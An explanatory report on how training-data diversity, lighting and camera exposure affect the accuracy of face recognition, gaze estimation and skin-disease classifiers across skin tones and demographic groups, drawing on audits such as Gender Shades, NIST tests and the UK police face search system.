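# Training-data diversity in vision models for unseen users: skin tone, lighting, cameras and fairness

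## Why a vision model can fail for people it was not trained on

In computer vision, training-data diversity is the range of people, lighting and cameras in the images developers use to build a system. It matters most for systems that process pictures of people, such as face matching on phones and at borders, eye and hand tracking in headsets, and software that sorts photographs of skin lesions. Developers train such a system on pictures of one set of people, but a far larger set uses it. An unseen user is someone whose images were not in the training data, and for most products nearly every customer is one. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* notes that researchers have reported for more than thirty years that face recognition accuracy varies with race, gender and age. Such differences can arise from the ordinary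 way of building a model, without anyone programming them in.

### Fitting a model to labelled images

A vision model is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, its parameters. Most publicly available face matchers have tens of millions. A grid of pixel values goes in and an answer comes out, such as "melanoma" or a direction in space. Nobody writes down the rule that connects the two. Developers gather images whose correct answers (labels) they already know, then run a procedure that repeats one small step a very large number of times: compute the model's answers for a few images, measure how far those answers lie from the labels with a number called the loss, and nudge every parameter in the direction that shrinks the loss. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, write the goal, apart from an optional penalty term, as

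$$\hat{f} = \arg\min_{f} \sum_{i} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

where $x_i$ is a training image, $y_i$ its label and $\ell$ the loss. The sum runs over the training images and nothing else.

A model with millions of parameters can nearly memorize its training images, so developers hold some images back, usually at random, and measure the error on those. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) explains that a random split gives both parts the same distribution, because their images were produced and selected in the same way. A low test error therefore indicates only that the error will be about as low on further images produced and selected that way. A good score on photographs from a university laboratory does not show that the model will work in a kitchen with one weak bulb. According to *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max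 Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, accuracy figures do not transfer even between similar datasets, although the ranking of models mostly does. A buyer can use a published benchmark to pick the better of two products, but not to predict the error on site.

A distribution shift is a difference between the people, rooms or cameras in the training data and those in use. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of ten datasets, treats all data as a mixture of domains, such as individual hospitals, cameras or populations. The domains in use may be missing from training, as when a hospital buys software built on other hospitals' scans, or they may be present in the wrong proportions. On all ten datasets, standard training gave substantially worse results outside the training distribution than inside it. However, Koh and colleagues chose these datasets because they showed such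 a drop, and they list other shifts, including driving scenes from new locations, that did no appreciable harm. A shift therefore doesn't guarantee failure, but it is a reason to measure the model's performance again.

Gaze estimation models, which compute where a person is looking, can be less accurate on images from outside their training dataset. The model in *Driver Gaze Target Identification via Gaze Estimation and Structured Driving Scene Understanding* (2026) had an average error of 4.23° on the test portion of ETH-XGaze, the laboratory dataset that supplied its training images, and 6.93° on MPIIFaceGaze, a set of laptop webcam pictures. One change to the model's design reduced the error by 0.08° on ETH-XGaze and 0.38° on MPIIFaceGaze, so a developer who tested only on ETH-XGaze would have seen little of the improvement.

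### The person, the room and the camera

Two datasets can differ in many ways at once, including people's skin, eyelids, hair and glasses, the lighting in the rooms, and the cameras' lenses and positions. If a model does worse on one dataset, it is therefore hard to tell which difference is responsible. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) helps separate these factors by describing the subject, environment and camera separately for each of 10,318 images of 1,981 people.

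An experiment can also change one factor while holding the others constant. *Gaze4HRI* (Sezer, Küçük et al., 2026) filmed 52 people with a camera on a robot arm, recorded their true gaze direction with motion capture, and ran existing gaze models on the video without retraining them.

Lighting, camera position and differences between people can all affect the accuracy of gaze-estimation models. With the same people and the same camera, MCGaze had an average error of 13.24° when the lamp was at half brightness and 19.08° when it was at a tenth. With the lamp at full brightness, moving the camera through a 60° arc around the person raised GazeTR's error from 11.50° to 14.42°, but PureGaze showed no reliable change. Differences between people were at least as large as either effect. With a fixed camera and full light, PureGaze had a mean error of 10.19° and a standard deviation across participants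 of 9.42°, which implies that the model was very far off for some people. The participants were mostly young men, so the spread in the general population may well be wider.

*SeetaPsych v1.0* (2026), an open-source toolkit for psychological measurement, reports a similar result for a laptop screen. One gaze model's mean error was 5.82 cm across 58 adults absent from the training data, compared with 2.35 cm for the participant on whom it did best.

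A test of how a vision model performs on new people needs a subject-disjoint split, in which no person appears in both the training and the test data. MPIIGaze, a widely used gaze dataset, contains about 213,000 images of just 15 people. A random split of the images puts all 15 in both parts, so the test measures performance on familiar faces. Splitting by person does not change the room or the camera. *EyeTheia* (2026), an eye-tracking toolbox, uses the full-face version of MPIIGaze partly because it is organised by person, which permits such a split, and partly because its laptop images match the intended use. Models trained on datasets with a different camera placement, viewing distance or screen shape often generalise poorly, however many people those datasets contain.

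### Average error and group error

Developers usually report one error figure for everybody. If group $g$ makes up a share $p_g$ of the test set and has error rate $R_g$, the overall error is a weighted sum:

$$R = \sum_{g} p_g \times R_g$$

If a model has an error rate of 1% for 95% of the people in a test set and 20% for the other 5%, its overall error rate is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 20% = 1.95%, which looks good. Among 10,000 people, though, the model fails for 95 of the 9,500 in the large group and 100 of the 500 in the small one, so 5% of the people experience more than half of the errors. If the same model is used in a district where the two groups are equally common, its overall error rate rises to 10.5%.

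Training minimises an average error in which each group is weighted by its share of the training images. Suppose the small group makes up 5% of the images, and some adjustment would lower its error by a full percentage point but raise the large group's by a tenth of a point. The average error would rise by 0.045 points, so training would reject the adjustment, without anyone having to intend it. This is only roughly true, because training minimises the loss and not the error rate itself.

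The performance gap is the difference or the ratio between a model's error rates for two groups, here 19 percentage points or a factor of 20. These two measures can change differently. In an example from the Federation of American Scientists, a system's error rates fall from 4% and 2% to 2% and 1%, which halves the difference but leaves the ratio unchanged. The difference probably matters more for unlocking a phone. In a police search, poor photographs raise all error rates, so a high ratio under good conditions may indicate a large difference under bad ones. General progress has not closed the gap so far. Singal (2026), in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, reports new leaders in the US government's face matching tests and continuing differences between groups.

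### Classifying, matching and estimating

This report has so far used "error" in several senses, and much confusion in public debate comes from mixing them. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019), a study by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates three tasks, including classification and estimation. A classifier assigns an image to one of a fixed list of categories, and its error is the share of wrong assignments. An estimator returns a quantity, such as age or gaze direction, and its error is the distance between the computed and true values. For gaze, that distance is the angle between the two directions, and at 60 cm from a screen, an error of 5° is about 5 cm on the screen.

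A face matcher decides whether two pictures show the same person. Training adjusts its parameters to raise a similarity score when they do and lower it when they don't. The operator picks a threshold, and the system declares a match when the score exceeds it. Because training produces a general method for turning any face into a list of numbers, the matcher can work for people outside its training set, as its users normally are.

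The false match rate (FMR) is the share of comparisons between two different people that the system wrongly accepts as the same person. The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of comparisons between two pictures of the same person that it wrongly rejects. Raising the threshold lowers the FMR and raises the FNMR, so neither figure means much alone. Government users typically want an FNMR below 5% at an FMR of 0.1% or less, according to *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026). The best system in NIST's tests in January 2025 had an FNMR of 0.13% at an FMR of 0.003%. Even at that FMR, a search through 100,000 photographs would produce about three false matches if each comparison carried the same independent risk, so searches need a stricter threshold than one-to-one checks.

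Problems with lighting and cameras tend to affect a different error rate than gaps in the training data do. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that under-exposure of dark skin, over-exposure of fair skin, or a camera at the wrong height for a very tall person makes two pictures of the same face less alike, which raises the false non-match rate (FNMR). False matches occur even in excellent photographs. If a group is rare in the training data, training does little to select for features that distinguish its members, so the model gives high similarity scores to different people from that group.

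Nearly all operators use one threshold for everyone, so such a shift in scores directly raises the FMR. Choosing a separate threshold for each group in a test makes the problem seem smaller than it is. *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026) strongly advises against this and follows ISO/IEC 19795-10, which recommends using a single global threshold and reporting FMR and FNMR separately for each group.

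People often quote evidence about one task as evidence about another. Gender Shades, a 2018 audit, tested software that classifies gender, but Grother and colleagues complain that it is widely cited as evidence about face matching, which it did not examine. This mistake can reverse a conclusion. In tests by Xiang and colleagues, models that find faces in a picture were more accurate for people with she/her pronouns than for people with he/him pronouns, while models that match faces were less accurate for the she/her group. Variety in the training data that helps one task may also do little for another, because a face matcher has to preserve whatever distinguishes one person from another and a gaze estimator has to discard it.

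### Why varied data should help

One reason to expect a benefit is coverage. Training constrains the function only around the images it contains; for a kind of face or light that is missing, the output is whatever the parameters happen to give. Adding such images brings more of the conditions of use inside the region where low error is a reasonable expectation. Rolf and colleagues model a group's error as

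$$R_g \approx \sigma_g^2\, n_g^{-a} + \tau_g^2\, n^{-b} + \delta_g$$

where $n_g$ is the number of training images from the group, $n$ the number from everyone, and the other symbols are constants that one estimates from data. The leading term shrinks with the group's own images and the middle one with anybody's. The last is a floor that more data of the same sort will not lower. Because of the powers, returns diminish. If $a$ is one half and the groups are otherwise alike, 500 extra images reduce the leading term about fifty times as much for a group that has 500 as for a group that has 9,500.

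Training on more datasets can make a gaze model more accurate for some gaze directions but less accurate for others. *FlexGaze* (2026) further trained a model on four gaze datasets and tested it on a fifth, ETH-XGaze. The error fell by 5.3° for people looking within 30° of the camera but rose by 6.5° for everyone looking elsewhere.

Sezer and colleagues compared the same model designs after training on different datasets. Across the four lamp settings, PureGaze had errors of 10° to 12° after training on ETH-XGaze and 15° to 18° after training on Gaze360. The researchers attribute the smaller errors to the diversity of ETH-XGaze. This is good evidence that training data matter, but weaker evidence about which property of the data reduced the errors. Gaze360 has more than twice as many people (238 against 110), while ETH-XGaze has six times as many images, sixteen controlled lighting conditions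 and cleaner labels. GazeTR did better with Gaze360 in one test, in which people looked straight into a moving camera.

The other reason is that a model can learn accidental links in its training data. Geirhos and colleagues describe a model that detected pneumonia on X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It relied on marks that identified the hospital, such as a metal token, because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than others. Suppose that every dark-skinned person in a hand tracker's training set sat in a dim room. Skin tone and room brightness then carry the same information, and the model can reach the same low loss by relying on either one. A random test split contains the same link, so the problem can go unnoticed until a dark-skinned customer uses the tracker by a sunny window. Adding pictures of dark-skinned people in bright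 rooms and light-skinned people in dim ones breaks the link, because a model that confuses skin tone with brightness then makes errors during training, where the fitting procedure can correct them.

Covering every skin tone and every level of light is not enough, because a dataset can still pair them unevenly. Geirhos and colleagues argue that the shortcuts a model learns from such pairings survive even when a dataset grows by orders of magnitude. The dataset needs to cover combinations of attributes, and the number of combinations grows quickly with each attribute added. Xiang and colleagues' 10,318 images fall into 1,234 groups by age, pronoun, ancestry and skin tone, with a median of nine images per group.

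Accidental links can mislead researchers as well as models. Race, as a label, is linked to several confounders, which are factors that vary with group membership and themselves change the error rate. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (Pangelinan, Krishnapriya and colleagues, 2023) describes an attempt to isolate one of them, skin tone. Many studies report a higher false match rate (FMR) for African Americans. Using mugshots of African American men taken under controlled lighting, researchers compared skin tone ratings in two sets of image pairs, each pair showing two different men. Pairs in the first set scored just above a common threshold, one with an FMR of 1 in 10,000, and so counted as false matches. Pairs in the second set had ordinary scores. If dark skin caused false matches, the men in the first set should have had darker skin, but they did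 not with either of the two matchers tested. Hardly any of the men had light skin, so the test covers a limited range of tones. Still, it suggests that adding darker skin to the training set, without more variety in the faces themselves, might not change the false match rate much.

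## Documented failures of vision systems built on narrow datasets

Since 2018, auditors have measured large performance gaps in several kinds of vision system. Showing that narrow training data caused a gap is much harder, because companies rarely disclose whose pictures they trained on. Outsiders can test commercial face software but mostly have to guess at its training data. Researchers who work on gaze and skin disease often use public datasets, so they can at least count who is in them.

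### Gender Shades and commercial gender classifiers

In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, an audit of commercial software that classified faces as male or female. They first examined two photo collections that developers used to test face software. People with lighter skin made up 79.6% of one, IJB-A, and 86.2% of the other, Adience. A classifier that misclassified half of the darker-skinned people in Adience would lose only about seven percentage points of overall accuracy.

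Buolamwini and Gebru collected portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries to get a more even mix of genders and skin types. They grouped the portraits by gender and by the Fitzpatrick scale, which sorts skin into six types by how it reacts to sun. Then they ran classifiers from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii on all the portraits.

IBM's classifier was wrong about 34.7% of darker-skinned women and 0.3% of lighter-skinned men. Megvii's error rates for the same groups were 34.5% and 0.8%, and Microsoft's were 20.8% and 0%. The highest rates for the two groups, 34.7% and 0.8%, therefore come from different classifiers, although Pangelinan and colleagues, like many others, attribute both to one.

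The audit left little doubt about the gap but could not establish its cause. IJB-A and Adience are test collections, and Buolamwini and Gebru had no access to the companies' training images. Some evidence came in June 2018, when Microsoft announced that it had expanded its training data and cut errors for people with darker skin by up to a factor of twenty. It had also improved the classifier, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the new data contributed.

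The 34.7% error rate is now out of date. When Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the audit for *Actionable Auditing* (2019), the error rate for darker-skinned women was 1.5% with Microsoft's software, 4.1% with Megvii's and 17.0% with IBM's. These figures may make the software look slightly better than it was, since by then the companies knew what sort of photographs the auditors used. Amazon's software, which the first audit had not covered, had an error rate of 31.4%. Microsoft stopped offering gender classification to new customers in 2022.

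### Face matching in NIST's tests

In 2017, a year before *Gender Shades*, Apple put the chance that a random stranger could unlock someone's iPhone X with their face at about one in a million. Soon afterwards, some Chinese users reported that their phones opened for other people, according to Pangelinan and colleagues. These reports were too few to establish an error rate, but a government laboratory later measured error rates for face matching on a large scale.

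Grother and colleagues tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs came from four US government collections: police mugshots, applications for immigration benefits, visa applications and border crossings. They were used only for testing, and what the developers had trained on remained unknown. Only the mugshots had race labels. For the other collections, the researchers used country of birth as a proxy for race and included only 24 countries with little long-distance immigration.

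The false match rate often differed between groups by a factor of 10, and sometimes by more than 100. On the immigration photographs, it was highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia and lowest for people from Eastern Europe. On the mugshots, it was highest for American Indians. Women had higher rates than men, though sex had a smaller effect than race. Children and the elderly had higher rates than the middle-aged.

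False non-match rates mostly differed between groups by less than a factor of three, and which groups had the highest rates depended on the photographs. These were Asian and American Indian people in the standardised mugshots, and generally people born in Africa and the Caribbean in the lower-quality border photographs. Because the pattern varies with photo quality, it is weak evidence about the systems' training data.

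The study's best clue about training data is where the developers worked. A number of algorithms from China reversed the usual pattern and had low false match rates on East Asian faces. NIST also reports that algorithms developed in Asia showed no dramatic difference between Asian and Caucasian faces. All the algorithms processed the same photographs, so if East Asian faces were simply harder to tell apart or badly photographed, the Chinese algorithms should have had high false match rates on them too. The cause must therefore lie at least partly in how developers built the algorithms, and the obvious explanation is that Chinese companies train on more Chinese faces.

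That is still an inference from nationality. Companies in different countries may also use different test sets to compare designs and hear complaints from different customers. Grother called the result an encouraging sign for diverse training data, but stressed that the study had not looked into causes.

Pangelinan and colleagues, however, replaced one version of ArcFace, a widely used open-source face matcher, with a version trained on a newer dataset, Glint-360K. Overall accuracy rose, but the same differences between groups remained. This doesn't refute the training-data explanation, since a newer dataset isn't necessarily more varied, but it does suggest that better data in general will not close the gap by itself.

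Even in 2019, some of the most accurate face recognition algorithms showed no detectable difference in false matches between groups. Grother and colleagues found this in searches of 1.6 million FBI mugshots, though many other algorithms returned more false matches for African American women.

Developers have since replaced most of the software in that study, and NIST keeps testing the new versions. Its current comparisons are stricter because both people in a pair have the same sex, age group and region of birth, which rules out easy comparisons such as a young man with an old woman. NIST sets each algorithm's threshold to give an overall FMR of 3 in 100,000, then compares the rates across five regions, five age groups and both sexes. It last updated its table of these rates in March 2025. NIST now also lists under-representation in training data as a possible cause of false match gaps, which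 goes further than the 2019 study did. Singal reported that the gaps were still there in September 2026.

### The British police search system

British police forces and other agencies search the Police National Database by face about 25,000 times a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests on the system. An officer submits a picture of an unknown person, perhaps a still from a doorbell camera, and Cognitec's software compares it with about 19 million photographs of people in custody and returns the most similar ones. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) gives error rates for this software by ethnicity, sex and age.

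The test set contained photographs of 401 volunteers, who were either police cadets or from agencies for actors and extras. The laboratory searched for them among about 180,000 real custody photographs, with about 30,000 for each sex in each of three ethnic groups. The database also held a picture of the volunteer in 3,513 searches. It did not in another 3,914, so any candidate above the threshold was a false match. The false positive identification rate is the share of these 3,914 searches that returned such a candidate. It is far higher than the FMR because each search makes about 180,000 comparisons.

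The software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches when that person was in the database and there was no threshold. Problems arose when the person was not in the database. The rates below are percentages of searches.

| Person in the submitted picture | Threshold 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.6 | 8.4 |
| White women | 0.0 | 0.1 | 3.2 | 14.9 |
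| Asian men | 0.4 | 5.3 | 15.8 | 38.6 |
| Asian women | 0.0 | 3.0 | 20.9 | 48.0 |
| Black men | 0.0 | 0.4 | 6.2 | 26.8 |
| Black women | 1.2 | 9.9 | 38.5 | 71.6 |

At a threshold of 0.80, the rate for all Black volunteers was 5.5%, but it differed 25-fold between women and men. Such differences are why auditors look at intersectional groups, which are defined by several attributes at once. The rate also differed by age, at 0.1% for volunteers over 41 and 5.2% for those aged 21 to 29.

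Newspapers reported that the software produced false matches for Black women almost 100 times as often as for white women. That ratio is correct at a match threshold of 0.80, but it is very imprecise because the white women's rate of 0.1% has a standard error of 0.1 percentage points. At a threshold of 0.70, the ratio falls to about five, but the difference between the two rates grows from 10 percentage points to 57.

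At the strictest setting, 0.90, the software made no false matches, but it missed 13% of the Black volunteers it should have found, 9% of the white ones and 2% of the Asian ones. Because Asian volunteers had the fewest misses at this setting but many false matches at another, the software apparently gives pairs of Asian faces high similarity scores whether or not they show the same person.

A false match harms the person in the database, who may become a suspect and who usually belongs to the same demographic group as the person in the submitted picture. The National Physical Laboratory therefore estimated who would be falsely matched if the submitted pictures had the same demographic mix as arrests. Black women account for about 1% of the arrests it used, but at a threshold of 0.70 they would be 9% of the top-ranked false matches. White men account for 69% of arrests but would be 29% of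 those false matches. The real numbers will differ because the test database held equal numbers from each group and the police database does not.

The laboratory did not examine Cognitec's training data, so its results cannot show that the data caused the gap. A shortage of dark-skinned people is unlikely to explain the gap by itself, because Black men had far fewer false matches than Asian men at every threshold in the table. A shortage of Black women in particular would fit the results better, but so might something in the test pictures, such as hairstyles.

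Officials knew of the bias long before the public did. Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that police chiefs learned of it in September 2024 and ordered a higher match threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. The share of searches that produced a potential match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were losing leads, and the chiefs reversed the order a month later. Ministers first heard of the bias in October 2024, according to a government answer in Parallel Parliament's *Biometrics*. The data protection regulator, the ICO, learned of it only just before publication, and its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) called the delay disappointing.

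The Home Office has refused to say which threshold the police use, but it says the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches at the operational setting. In the published results, the software reaches that rate only at thresholds of 0.80 or below, where the gaps are large.

The government has bought a replacement from another company, Idemia. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia tests reports settings with high accuracy and no significant variation between groups. The accuracy matters as much as the lack of variation, since the old software also had no false matches for any group at 0.90 but missed more people. By November 2026, the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) was describing the new algorithm as "without bias", which is a stronger claim than the summary makes. Forces can begin using the algorithm in 2027. The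 same announcement promises a requirement for independent bias testing and a watchdog that can seek court injunctions against forces that break the rules.

The old facial recognition system still depends on officers to catch its mistakes. The police inspectorate reported in November 2026 that some investigators did not know that a match was only a lead, not evidence. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's coverage, adds that officers relied too heavily on matches in a small number of cases. Forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, but nobody has counted the people police questioned because of a false match.

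### Gaze estimation

Training data is easier to examine in gaze research because the main datasets are public. These datasets don't include ethnicity labels, however, so Akgül, Şahin and Kalkan (2026) added them in *Investigating Bias and Fairness in Appearance-based Gaze Estimation*. They used a classifier to label each recorded person's ethnicity and gender, and a human annotator corrected the obvious mistakes.

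Gaze360, a dataset of people filmed looking in all directions, has 118,650 images labelled Caucasian (60%), 64,041 labelled Asian (32%) and 12,950 labelled Afro-American (7%). GazeCapture, a dataset of pictures from phones and tablets, is about 75% Caucasian and 7% Afro-American. Image counts overstate the variety of people: if Gaze360's 238 participants contributed equally, only about 16 would be labelled Afro-American.

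Akgül and colleagues trained five existing models on Gaze360 and measured their errors on that dataset and on GazeCapture, which they had not used for training. The table gives the average error in degrees for two of the three ethnic groups.

| Model | Gaze360, Caucasian | Gaze360, Afro-American | GazeCapture, Caucasian | GazeCapture, Afro-American |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrossGaze | 9.8 | 10.7 | 16.8 | 21.2 |
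| GazeTR | 10.2 | 11.7 | 19.5 | 20.0 |
| L2CS-Net | 10.4 | 11.8 | 18.1 | 19.7 |
| MCGaze | 10.3 | 11.7 | 40.8 | 37.7 |
| PureGaze | 10.7 | 12.3 | 16.4 | 18.6 |

On Gaze360 the gap is between 0.8° and 1.5°, which few users would notice when the average error is already 10°. The gap can grow much larger under a distribution shift. CrossGaze has the smallest gap of the five models on Gaze360 but the largest on GazeCapture, 4.4°, so a developer who relied on Gaze360 to choose the fairest model would have chosen wrongly. GazeTR's gap, however, shrank from 1.5° on Gaze360 to 0.4° on GazeCapture.

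With MCGaze the gap reversed, and the model became more accurate for people labelled Afro-American. The reversal is weak evidence about fairness, because MCGaze had stopped working for everybody. People in GazeCapture are looking at a small screen close to the camera, so a program that always predicted "straight at the camera" would probably have an error well below 40°.

Some evidence supports the idea that the make-up of Gaze360 caused the gap. All five models have lower errors on that dataset for groups with more images, with the lowest errors for Caucasian people, higher errors for Asian people and the highest for Afro-American people. But the same people appear in each test, so the five results are not independent. If a few of the Afro-American participants sat in poor light, every model would show the same gap. The significance tests don't rule this out, because they treat each frame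 as a separate observation even when many frames show the same person.

Underrepresentation in the training data doesn't explain some other results well. Gaze360 has slightly more images of men than of women, yet all five models had larger errors for men. On GazeCapture, GazeTR was 2.9° more accurate for Asian people than for Caucasian people, even though there were nearly twice as many training images of Caucasian people.

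Akgül and colleagues themselves suggest other causes, including lower contrast around the eyes and recording conditions that happen to vary with ethnicity. Giving the smaller groups more weight in training did not reliably narrow the gaps, which is consistent with such confounders being partly responsible.

### Skin-disease classifiers

Skin image datasets appear even more lopsided. David Wen and colleagues reviewed 21 open datasets for *Characteristics of publicly available skin cancer image datasets* (2022) and found a recorded skin type for only 2,436 of 106,950 images. Of those 2,436 images, ten showed Fitzpatrick type V skin and one showed type VI, the darkest.

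In 2022, Roxana Daneshjou, Kailas Vodrahalli and colleagues published *Disparities in dermatology AI performance on a diverse, curated clinical image set*, which tested dermatology AI on light and dark skin. Their dataset, Diverse Dermatology Images, contains 656 photographs of 570 patients from Stanford's clinics, all with diagnoses confirmed by laboratory tests on tissue. Of the photographs, 208 show skin of types I and II and 207 show types V and VI. The researchers matched the light-skinned and dark-skinned patients by age, gender and kind of diagnosis so that a difference in the mix of diseases would not be mistaken for an effect of skin tone.

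They tested three classifiers that label skin lesions as benign or malignant: ModelDerm, DeepDerm and a model trained on HAM10000, a public dataset of about 10,000 images from Austria and Australia. They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen malignant lesion higher than a randomly chosen benign one, so random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

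| Classifier | Original test | Diverse Dermatology Images, types I and II | Diverse Dermatology Images, types V and VI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 0.93 to 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| DeepDerm | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| HAM10000 model | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

DeepDerm was no better than chance at identifying malignant lesions on dark skin. At its usual threshold, it flagged 69% of the malignant lesions on light skin and 23% of those on dark skin. In practice, it would falsely reassure about three out of four dark-skinned patients with a malignant lesion.

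Much of the drop, however, is unrelated to skin tone. The HAM10000 model's score fell by 0.20 from its original test to Stanford's light-skinned patients, and was a further 0.15 lower for dark-skinned patients. The camera is probably one reason. HAM10000 consists of close-ups taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifier with its own light that doctors press against the skin, whereas the Stanford pictures are ordinary clinical photographs. Stanford's cases also included many uncommon diseases, on which all three classifiers did badly.

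The evidence that training data caused the remaining gap is stronger here than for any of the face systems. Dark skin was nearly absent from the public datasets, the researchers had matched the patients, and further training on the Stanford images closed the gap between light and dark skin. Labels may also cause errors. Dermatologists who looked at the same photographs were also less accurate on dark skin, and developers often use dermatologists' opinions to label training images. A model trained on those labels would learn some of their mistakes, however many dark-skinned patients the dataset contained.

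In *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones* (2024), Matthew Groh and colleagues showed 364 images of skin disease to 389 dermatologists and 459 primary-care doctors. Both groups were about four percentage points less accurate on dark skin than on light skin. Suggestions from a classifier designed to work equally well on all skin tones raised the accuracy of both groups by more than a third, but the gap between light and dark skin widened among the primary-care doctors.

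## How light, skin and camera exposure shape the image

The same camera in the same room records some faces in more detail than others, so part of the performance gap between light and dark skin can arise before the model processes the picture. Varied training data may help a model make better use of a poor picture, but it cannot restore detail that the sensor never captured.

### From the lamp to the pixel

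A colour camera measures light in three channels, which respond mainly to red, green and blue. A lamp gives off more light at some wavelengths than at others, skin reflects a different fraction of each wavelength, and each channel is more sensitive to some wavelengths than to others. To get the value of one channel at one pixel, multiply these three quantities at every wavelength, add up the products and then apply the camera's own adjustments:

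$$V_c = f\Big(w_c \, k \sum_{\lambda} E(\lambda)\, R(\lambda)\, S_c(\lambda)\Big)$$

Here $E$ is the light from the lamp, $R$ the reflectance of the skin and $S_c$ the sensitivity of channel $c$. The factor $k$ is the exposure, which depends on the lens opening, the shutter time and the amplification. The white balance $w_c$ is a multiplier for each channel that makes a grey wall look grey under a yellowish bulb as well as in daylight. The tone curve $f$ brightens the shadows and fits the result between 0 (black) and 255 (white).

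Only $R$ is a property of the person. It varies mainly with melanin, a pigment near the surface of the skin that absorbs visible light (Marasco and Junior, 2025, *Pigment-Aware*). Barnes, Allen and Tsai (2019) collected a large set of measured skin spectra to find out how much $R$ varies (*Reference data set and variability study for human skin reflectance*).

An ordinary camera records a sum that mixes the effects of skin and lamp, not $R$ alone. Skin that reflects 40% of the light gives about the same value under a weak lamp as skin that reflects 8% under a lamp five times as strong. Koschan, Chang and Abidi consider the two effects nearly impossible to separate in ordinary images, although multispectral cameras, which record many narrow bands of wavelengths, can do it. The skin pixels alone are therefore not enough to tell whether a face is dark or badly lit.

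### Exposure, clipping and noise

A simple automatic exposure system measures the average brightness of the scene and adjusts $k$ until that average comes out as middle grey, roughly the grey of a surface that reflects 18% of the light. The background therefore affects how bright a face looks. In front of a white wall that reflects 72%, a camera that meters mostly the wall cuts the exposure by two stops (each stop is a doubling or halving of the light), and a face that reflects 8% comes out as dark as a 2% surface would in front of a middle-grey wall. Many phones now meter the face instead, but this helps only when the software detects the face.

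Too much exposure causes clipping, in which every part of the skin brighter than the maximum a pixel can record gets the same value. Later processing cannot recover the lost differences.

Suppose two people stand side by side in the same light, and one face reflects 40% of it while the other reflects 8%. The lighter face is five times as bright, a difference of 2.3 stops. If the sensor clips at the brightness of a surface that reflects all the light, raising the exposure by 2.3 stops would give the darker face the signal that the lighter one had before, but would push the lighter face to twice the clipping level. The camera can add at most 1.3 stops before the lighter face clips, and a shiny forehead would clip well before that.

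The darker face also has more noise relative to its signal. Photons arrive at random, so a pixel that collects $N$ photons on average fluctuates by about $\sqrt{N}$. If a pixel on the lighter face collects 10,000 photons, one on the darker face collects 2,000. The noise is then about 100 photons on the lighter face and 45 on the darker one, which makes the ratio of signal to photon noise about 2.2 times higher on the lighter face. Brightening the picture afterwards does not improve this ratio, because it multiplies the noise along with the signal.

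The disadvantage grows in dim light, where the camera's electronics also add noise. With 100 and 20 photons and an electronic noise of 5, the signal-to-noise ratios are 8.9 and 3.0, a factor of three. Such noise can affect a model's output. *Robustness Disparities in Face Detection* (2022) compares the output of three commercial and three academic face detectors on the same photographs with and without natural kinds of noise, and reports that the leading detectors generally handled the noise poorly.

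Skin reflectance varies even more than the illustrative figures of 40% and 8% suggest. *Assessing variation in human skin tone to inform face recognition system design* (Vemury and Sirotin, 2022) describes colour measurements on the temples of more than 1,000 volunteers at a US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) test facility. Lightness ranged from 23 to 66 on a scale from 0 (black) to 100 (white). That corresponds to a reflectance of about 4% for the darkest face and 35% for the lightest, a range of 3.2 stops.

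Camera makers have not always designed for the full range of skin tones. In the colour film era, Kodak sent photo laboratories reference cards with a portrait of a light-skinned woman, and technicians adjusted their printers until her skin looked right. Kodak did not issue a card showing women of several skin tones until the 1990s. According to *Camera Measurement of Physiological Vital Signs* (2021), digital camera makers have often optimised their products for affluent Western and Asian customers, so the cameras capture lighter skin better.

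Colour calibration charts have a similar gap. Vemury and Sirotin checked the skin-like patches on several charts and found that the darkest patch on two common ones has a lightness of 36, or about 9% reflectance, more than twice the reflectance of the darkest face they measured. An extended chart goes down to a lightness of 25 but also includes patches too light for any face. *Improving Image Equity* describes a newer approach that uses printed faces in a range of skin tones for checking the exposure and colour of cameras that detect faces.

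### Eleven cameras and one face matcher

If dark skin loses detail mainly because of exposure and noise, a better camera should narrow the gap even when the face matcher stays the same. Cook, Howard and colleagues tested this in *Demographic Effects in Facial Recognition and Their Dependence on Image Acquisition* (2019). At a DHS trial in 2018, eleven commercial systems each photographed a diverse group of 363 volunteers in a controlled setting. The researchers then used one leading commercial matcher to compare each picture with another of the same person.

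In one study, researchers estimated the lightness of each person's face (skin reflectance) from the enrolment photographs and fitted a linear model to see which characteristics went with lower similarity scores. Age, gender, height and glasses all mattered, but skin reflectance had the strongest effect. People with darker skin got lower scores and took longer to get through the system. Skin reflectance predicted both the scores and the times better than self-reported race.

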